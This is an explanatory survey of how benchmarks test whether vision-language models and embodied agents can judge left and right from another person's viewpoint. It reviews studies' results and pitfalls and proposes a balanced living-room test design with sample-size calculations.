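A model can confuse left and right from another viewpoint even when it has the correct positions. SpatialClaw, an earlier system with measuring tools, scored 63.3% on ReVSI's direction questions with Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the same model without tools scored 78.3%. Gong and colleagues found cases where SpatialClaw's tools returned the correct positions and the model stated the rule for left and right correctly but applied it in reverse. Gemini scored 97.6% on the same questions with S-Agent 2.0, whose tools also put the result into words. As with R4, this score is evidence about the whole system, because the program has done the step being tested.

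### Guessing among the options

Most of these questions have a short list of possible answers. In SpatialToM, a random guess is right one time in three on questions about which object the partner means, but only one time in 64 when the model must name the exact set of cabinets out of six. Astra's 41.4% on the cabinets is therefore much better evidence of skill than its 52.0% on the objects. On the 20 object questions in the experiment with written records, Astra answered "unsure" every time, with or without the records, and scored 50% because that was the correct answer to ten of them.

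Chance is also too low a baseline for tests with predictable answers. The debiased VSI-Bench dropped most of the harder direction questions because their answers were predictable. Neither *SpatialToM* nor *Contextual Observer Grounding* reports a score without images, and Xiao and colleagues report neither that score nor a chance level for their three benchmarks. When the choice is between left and right, a model that always uses the camera's view will be right whenever the two views agree and wrong whenever they conflict, so its total score depends on the mix of items.

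### Left of what?

Most of these tests avoid the ambiguity of phrases such as "to the left of the car" by naming the viewpoint, as in "from the perspective of the cyclist".

Naming an object doesn't always make clear which side is its left or right. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, a window is on the right side of a projection wall, from the wall's own orientation. Someone looking at that wall would normally say the window is on the left, and few people think of walls as having a right-hand side. The researchers left kinds of object with no clear front out of LeRF's training, but the benchmarks include some.

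POVBench defines all directions from the speaker's position, which is natural for left and right but less so for "in front of". Under its rule, an object is "in front of" a chair if it is on the side nearest the speaker, even when the speaker is behind the chair. Many people would instead mean the side a sitter faces. "Front" items make up about a third of the benchmark, so this choice can affect many scores.

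Ambiguous questions are worth asking because people often don't say whose left they mean. But a fair test would also accept a request for clarification, which POVBench cannot score.

### Views that someone else chose

None of these tests requires exploration. The pictures, scans and videos are fixed, and usually include the evidence needed to answer. In SpatialToM, for example, Yin and colleagues check that the observer's view supports each answer. A robot in a real home might have to walk across the room to find out what its owner can see from the sofa, and these tests don't measure whether it would.

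More views of the same kind do not seem to solve the problem. Yin and colleagues varied the video Astra received from half a frame per second to two. Its accuracy at matching objects between the two agents' tours improved from 35% to 50%, or three questions out of 20, but the other question types showed no consistent gain. They also mention two benchmarks in which the agent acts for itself, ESI-Bench and Theory of Space, which mainly test what the explorer learns about a place rather than what someone else can see there.

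The questions also make it clear that another viewpoint matters, which household requests seldom do. To test whether Astra would consider another viewpoint unprompted, Yin and colleagues made two videos in which two agents must each fetch one object at the same time without talking. The partner will go to the cabinet where it saw an object, so the observer should choose the other one. When asked directly, Astra located both objects and correctly predicted where the partner would go in each video. When asked only for a plan, it chose the same cabinet both times, even though the partner would go to that cabinet in one of the videos.

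## Adding a viewpoint test to an embodied benchmark

A team that runs an embodied benchmark could leave it unchanged and report its agent's score on MindCube or a similar question set alongside the benchmark score. That would be enough if a model's score on viewpoint questions predicted how well it navigates or handles objects. Studies that measure both give mixed results.

### Does one score predict the other?

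In *Active Exploring like a Pigeon*, Deng, Zhang and Qi (2026) trained a small vision-language model on MindCube. It answered 80.5% of 1,050 test questions correctly, up from 33.2% before this training, which is about chance level. They then tested both versions on EmbodiedBench's navigation tasks, without training either on those tasks.

| Type of navigation task | Untrained model | After MindCube training | Trained model, with a language model reading the instructions |
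|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5.0% | 15.0% | not listed |
| Common sense | 11.7% | 0.0% | 15.0% |
| Complex instructions | 8.3% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Visual appearance | 5.0% | 16.7% | not listed |
| Long | 1.7% | 1.7% | not listed |
| Average | 6.3% | 6.7% | not listed |

The percentages are consistent with 60 tasks per type, which would mean the average rose by one task in 300. Deng and colleagues conclude that language, not spatial reasoning, limited the trained model, because it did better once a separate language model interpreted the instructions. But they list no result for the untrained model with the same help, and it might have gained as much. The 15.0% on common-sense tasks is only nine successes, two more than the untrained model had without that help.

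*BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison by using the same simulated scenes for questions, pointing tests and robot tasks. It tested whether a robot controller built on the small model Qwen3.5-4B went for the right object more often in tasks where the model itself gave better answers. Across 14 manipulation tasks, the rank correlation was between 0.56 and 0.71 for questions, depending on the version of the controller, and between 0.58 and 0.75 for pointing. With so few tasks, a correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9.

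Across ten navigation tasks, the correlation was weak. The model scored between 16.7% and 40.0% on the direction questions for those tasks, where guessing would score 25%, so it showed little skill that could produce a correlation. All of these figures compare tasks rather than models, so they don't show whether a model that answers better also controls a robot better.

*VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned nine models into robot controllers using the same small add-on. Models that scored better on general visual questions tended to control robots better on one simulated benchmark, Calvin, but not on two others, SimplerEnv and Libero. The smallest model, KosMos-2, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv. The nine SimplerEnv scores, each based on 96 trials, range from 44.8% to 60.4%, so noise could hide a real relationship there.

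Their second experiment is more informative because it changed a model's spatial skill directly. Extra training on spatial questions raised one model's VSI-Bench score by about 15%, but a controller built on the retrained model did no better on Calvin than one built on the original.

*Seeing Across Views* (2025) found that spatial and robotic accuracy rise together among the stronger commercial models, while most open models are near chance on both. *Lost on Campus* (2026), which tests outdoor navigation, concludes that a partial grasp of spatial language does not reliably carry over to movement. The highest success rate was below 10%.

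Some developers report both spatial-test and robot-task scores for one model. *LightNav-0* (2026) raised a model's average on eight spatial benchmarks from 63.1% to 67.4% before training it to navigate. *Embodied-R1.5* (2026) scores a model on spatial tests and then, with an added action module, on simulated manipulation. Good scores on both do not show that better spatial reasoning led to better robot performance. To test that, developers would have to give a second copy of the model the same robot training without the spatial training.

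A separate viewpoint score is therefore a poor substitute for viewpoint questions in the benchmark. A team can add these questions if its simulator can render people, as VirtualHome does in the tests by Yin and colleagues.

### A person between a lamp and a plant

Suppose the agent starts in the hall of a simulated home, and the question is about someone in the living room. On a floor plan in metres, with the first number east and the second north, the living room door is at (0, 0). The person stands at (0, 4), half a metre from the far wall, with four objects around them:

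- a lamp on a cabinet at (−1.5, 4)
- a plant on another cabinet at (1.5, 4)
- a clock high on the wall at (0, 4.5)
- a bowl on a low table at (0, 2.5)

The agent has to find the living room, see which way the person is facing and identify the objects. The person's head and body should point the same way, or "left" becomes ambiguous.

The question is: "Someone is standing in the living room. Which of these is on that person's own left: the lamp, the plant, the clock or the bowl?"

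In the first scene, the person has their back to the door and the answer is the lamp. In the second, they face the door and the answer is the plant. The furniture, the starting position and the question stay the same, so this pair follows per-question balancing.

The cabinets and the wall keep the agent on the door's side of the line through the lamp, the person and the plant. From anywhere on that side, the lamp appears to the left of the person and the plant to the right, so the answer from the camera's view is always the lamp. Without the cabinets, the agent could stand behind the person in either scene, face the same way and read the answer from its own view. That would be sensible for a robot, but it would remove the need for perspective-taking.

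### Whose left, in so many words

The words "that person's own left" fix the frame of reference, with the person as the origin and their body defining the axes. "Which object is to the left of the person?" could also mean left from the camera's viewpoint. The question must not mention the person's heading, for example by calling them "the person facing the door". If it did, the text would differ between the two scenes, and the agent would not have to see which way the person is facing.

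*Theory of Space* (2026), which tests models after they have explored a place, instead tells the model to imagine standing at an object, facing the way the object faces, and asks where a second object is "relative to you". This makes the frame of reference clear, but it also means the model doesn't have to work out for itself that it should change viewpoint.

"In front of" and "behind" need more care than "left" and "right". Chen and colleagues instruct the model that the object farther from the camera is "in front of" the nearer one. POVBench, by Shirasaka and colleagues, uses almost the opposite rule, in which the space in front of an object is on the speaker's side. A model that learned one convention would fail on a test that used the other, however good its spatial skill.

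### Why a half turn is not enough

A model could get both scenes right with a shortcut. It could give the camera's answer when it sees the person's back, and swap left and right when it sees their face. Some recent models do seem to rely on swapping. Two more scenes, in which the person stands side-on to the door, expose this:

| The person faces | Object on their left | Camera's answer | Answer from the shortcut |
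|---|---|---|---|
| north, away from the door | lamp | lamp | lamp |
| south, towards the door | plant | lamp | plant |
| east | clock | lamp | lamp or plant |
| west | bowl | lamp | lamp or plant |

Each object is now the right answer in one of the four scenes. A model that always gives the same answer scores 25%, the average for random guessing, and one that uses the shortcut scores 50%.

The team should vary the objects from room to room, mirror half of the rooms, and ask about the person's right in half of them. Otherwise, a model trained on similar rooms could learn that lamps tend to be on the camera's left.

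Suitable rooms may be scarce. Shirasaka and colleagues looked for places to put an object beside a piece of furniture and found a usable spot on the left in 62% of cases and on the right in 58%. Rooms with space on both sides must be rarer, unless the team adding the test arranges the furniture itself.

### Agreeing and conflicting items

The camera's left and the person's left agree in the scene where the person has their back to the door, but conflict in the other three. The benchmark should report scores for the matching and conflicting scenes separately because an average over all four can hide what a model is doing.

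On the first two scenes, a model that always answers from the camera scores 100% on the agreeing item and 0% on the conflicting one. It finds the person and the objects correctly, and its mistake is to use the camera's viewpoint each time. Its average is still 50%, the same as guessing between the lamp and the plant. A developer who saw only the average might try to improve the model's object recognition, which would not help. Over all four scenes, the model averages 25%, which again looks like guessing.

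In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a test made up entirely of conflicting items. Each picture shows a card with a short string such as "81" and a toy monkey on the other side of the card. The model chooses what the monkey sees from four options: the accepted answer, the string as the camera sees it, a similar-looking string and an unrelated one. The 103 models averaged 9.0%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and 75.9% of all answers repeated the camera's view.

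However, the accepted answers are questionable. They are the strings turned upside down, so "81" becomes "18". The monkey would see that if the card lay flat between it and the camera, but the card stands upright, so the monkey would see a blank back or mirror writing. The result is therefore better evidence that models default to the camera's view than of how well they work out another one.

Including among the options the answer that is correct from the camera's view is still worth copying. In the living room design, a wrong "lamp" in a conflicting scene suggests that the model answered from the camera's view, while a wrong "bowl" suggests some other failure. In part of Yin and colleagues' route-guidance test, some wrong options would likewise be right from the observer's own position. GPT-6 Astra answered 65.2% of the 66 route-guidance questions correctly.

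### How many questions

For a score p on n independent questions, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

It is widest when p is 50%:

| Questions | Margin at a score of 50% |
|---|---|
| 80 | 11.0 points |
| 220 | 6.6 points |
| 400 | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points |

OpenEQA has 557 active questions in seven categories, or about 80 each if evenly spread. A score of 50% on one category is therefore compatible with a true rate from 39% to 61%.

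The number of questions needed depends on the size of the difference a team wants to detect. Twenty questions of each kind would be enough to identify a model that scores near 100% on agreeing items and near 0% on conflicting ones. But 220 questions in each group are barely enough to distinguish scores of 50% and 60%, because the margin of error for the difference between two groups of that size is 9.3 points. Comparing two models question by question on the same items usually requires fewer questions.

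The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If an agent can't find a living room, it will probably fail all four scenes set there, so 55 rooms with four scenes each provide less evidence than 220 separate rooms. With 220 rooms, ideally in different homes, each room supplies one agreeing item and three conflicting ones, for a total of 880 episodes.

An agent that rarely finds the person also produces fewer useful results. If it sees the necessary evidence in 60% of the 220 agreeing episodes, only those 132 test its perspective-taking, and the margin of error grows from 6.6 to 8.5 points.

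### A sample report card

All the numbers in this table are invented. The three models and the human participants each complete the same 880 episodes, and random guessing would score 25%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 28% | 46% | 38% | 93% |
| Blind score | 25% | 26% | 24% | not applicable |
| Options-only score | 25% | 24% | 26% | not applicable |
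| Evidence found | 90% | 91% | 20% | 99% |
| Score when evidence was found | 28% | 48% | 90% | 94% |
| Agreeing items (220) | 92% | 90% | 40% | 97% |
| Conflicting items, person facing the door (220) | 8% | 84% | 38% | 93% |
| Conflicting items, person side-on (440) | 6% | 5% | 37% | 91% |

"Evidence found" is the share of episodes in which the agent's own images show the correct object and show the person clearly enough to reveal their heading. The simulator can record which objects were in view, but a person only a few pixels tall is too small for their heading to be judged. The team can set a minimum size by asking people to judge the heading from images in which the person appears at different sizes.

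The blind and options-only scores should stay close to 25%, because every object is correct once per room. A score well above that would mean something other than the images, such as the order of the options, correlates with the answer.

The human participants should explore with the same camera and controls as the agent. If they do much worse on conflicting items than on agreeing ones, the wording might be unclear, or the task itself might be hard, just as people found it hard to follow a partner's perspective in the tabletop study with written instructions.

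### Reading three patterns

Model A's vision gain is only three points, but its split scores suggest that it does use its images and answers from the camera's view. It finds the evidence in 90% of episodes, and it gets nearly all the agreeing items right and nearly all the conflicting ones wrong. Better exploration would not help it, but training on other viewpoints might.

Model B has the highest overall score of the three models. It handles a person who faces the door almost as well as one who faces away, but it scores far below chance on the side-on items. A model that only swaps left and right would make the same mistake, answering "lamp" or "plant" when the right answer is the clock or the bowl. If the benchmark had only the first two scenes, Model B would average 87%, and a reader could easily conclude that it had nearly caught up with people.

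Model C scores about the same on every kind of item, which suggests that viewpoint is not its main problem. It finds the evidence in only 176 episodes, but it answers 90% of those correctly and guesses on the rest. It beats Model A overall, and it is a much better starting point for a team that wants perspective-taking than the 38% suggests.

The 176 episodes may be the easy ones, such as those in which the living room is next to the hall. The team can check by giving Model C images from a reference route in all 880 episodes, as in the evidence ladder by Garg and colleagues.

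Studies of robot arms have used such a control. In *GeoMind* (2026), naming the target and marking it in the image raised the same controller's success rate on the same tasks from 11.3% to 39.2%. When Chen and colleagues marked the correct target for their controller, the share of attempts aimed at the right object rose from 41.6% to 60.3%. In both cases, difficulty finding the target explained only part of the failures.

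### What the design still cannot test

Because the wording of the question makes clear that the person's own left matters, it does not test whether an agent would consider this unprompted. GPT-6 Astra failed to do so when it planned which cabinet to visit.

Answering a question also differs from acting on it. Chen and colleagues put a robot controller in rooms it knew from training and asked for a different object from the one it had learned to reach for there. It went for a wrong object in 70.0% of episodes. An action version of the living room test would ask the agent to fetch the object on the person's left and record which object it picks up. Picking up the lamp in a conflicting scene would count as a camera answer.

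All the items test left and right judgments, which require level 2 perspective-taking. Testing what the person can see would take separate scenes with furniture in the line of sight. The design also has only one person, who stands still and square to the walls. Real people sit, walk and turn their heads without turning their bodies, and several may be in the room at once.

A high score would reflect the whole system, as it does for R4 and S-Agent 2.0. An agent that estimates the person's position and heading and passes them to a geometry program could get every item right without its language model telling the person's left from its own. This may not matter for a household robot, but a team that wants to know what the language model can do would have to rerun the test without the program.
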